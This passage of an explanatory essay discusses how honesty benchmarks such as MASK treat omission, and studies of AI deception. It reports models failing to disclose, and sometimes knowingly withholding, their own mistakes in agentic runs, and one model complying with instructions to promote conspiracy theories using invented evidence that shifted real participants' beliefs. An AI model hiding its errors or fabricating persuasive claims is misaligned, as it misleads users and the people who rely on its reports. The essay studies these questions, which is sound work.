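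Ren and colleagues deliberately don't count omission as lying. In the speed-limit example, a neutral question might show that the model believes serious injuries fell. If the model then gives residents the four figures without saying whether injuries rose or fell overall, it hasn't contradicted that belief. The judge would probably record no clear answer, which MASK counts as evasion rather than a lie. The headline honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so an evasive answer scores the same as an honest one.

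Improvements on MASK have the same limit. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity while it wrote, using the difference between examples of honest and dishonest answers. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's honesty score from 20.8 to 38.0. The score does not measure whether the model also became more likely to mention evidence against its argument.

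*Deception by Omission* (October 2026) measures a different kind of omission, in which models fail to disclose their own mistakes. Mistakes went undisclosed in 36.4% of chat runs and 67.1% of agentic runs, in which a model works through a task over many steps. Models knowingly withheld mistakes in only 2.4% of chat runs and 5.3% of agentic runs, so most of the omissions were apparently not deliberate. The user is misinformed either way, but tests for deliberate deception or false statements would miss most of these omissions.

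According to *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a review of deception benchmarks, most benchmarks cover fabrication, while omission and true statements with misleading implications get much less attention. *DECOR* (2026) audits models using Information Manipulation Theory, which holds that people can deceive in conversation by saying too little, changing the subject or being vague, as well as by saying something false.

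### What the developers' rules allow

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how their models should behave, and both cover more than false statements. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say that, by default, a model should not mislead users by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. They also forbid a model to use selective emphasis to steer users toward its own agenda. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, rules out intentionally creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing.

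Both documents also allow persuasive writing. The Model Spec says a model should generally present a perspective from any part of the opinion spectrum when a user asks for it, but forbids helping to manipulate the political views of targeted individuals or groups. Anthropic's constitution applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions, which are statements the model presents as its own view, so writing a persuasive essay or one side of a debate at the user's request does not count as lying.

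This distinction protects a campaigner who orders a one-sided message about the speed limit more than the residents who later read it.

Published rules also don't show how models behave. In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told four models to promote conspiracy theories to the person they were talking to and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 97% of conversations, and 41% of its claims in favour of the theories were false. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complied in only 21% and mostly argued against the theories. Being allowed to invent evidence may have led some models to treat the task as a performance, but the participants were real people whose beliefs changed.

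### When one-sided argument is fair

One-sided argument is normal in public life. A defence lawyer does not present the prosecution's case, and no one expects a campaign leaflet to list the opponent's achievements. Competitive debaters argue whichever side they are given, and those in the 2026 experiments were paid to do so. A chatbot that had to add every counterargument to every cover letter, grant application or opinion piece would be less useful than a person doing the same work.

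Readers who know that a text is advocacy can allow for what it may have left out, as they would with an estate agent's description, and can look for the other side. One-sided cases are useful when both sides are available. A resident who reads the best case for each speed limit may learn more than one who reads a single cautious summary. Hackenburg and colleagues add that much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so they would judge a persuasive chatbot by whether it does better or worse than the advocacy it replaces.

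The defence is weaker in a private conversation with a chatbot. Courts and debates have an opposing side, but nobody in the chat is responsible for mentioning that injuries fell from 80 to 60. A person answering 300-word messages within a few minutes also has little time to look it up.

Telling readers that a text is advocacy helps only if they can work out what is missing. A resident may discount the four figures somewhat and still believe that injuries rose, because all the evidence they were shown suggests it. The campaign could avoid misleading residents and keep its one-sided argument by stating the total first, then explaining why the increases among cyclists and in Northside still justify a change. Residents would then have the figure they need to disagree.
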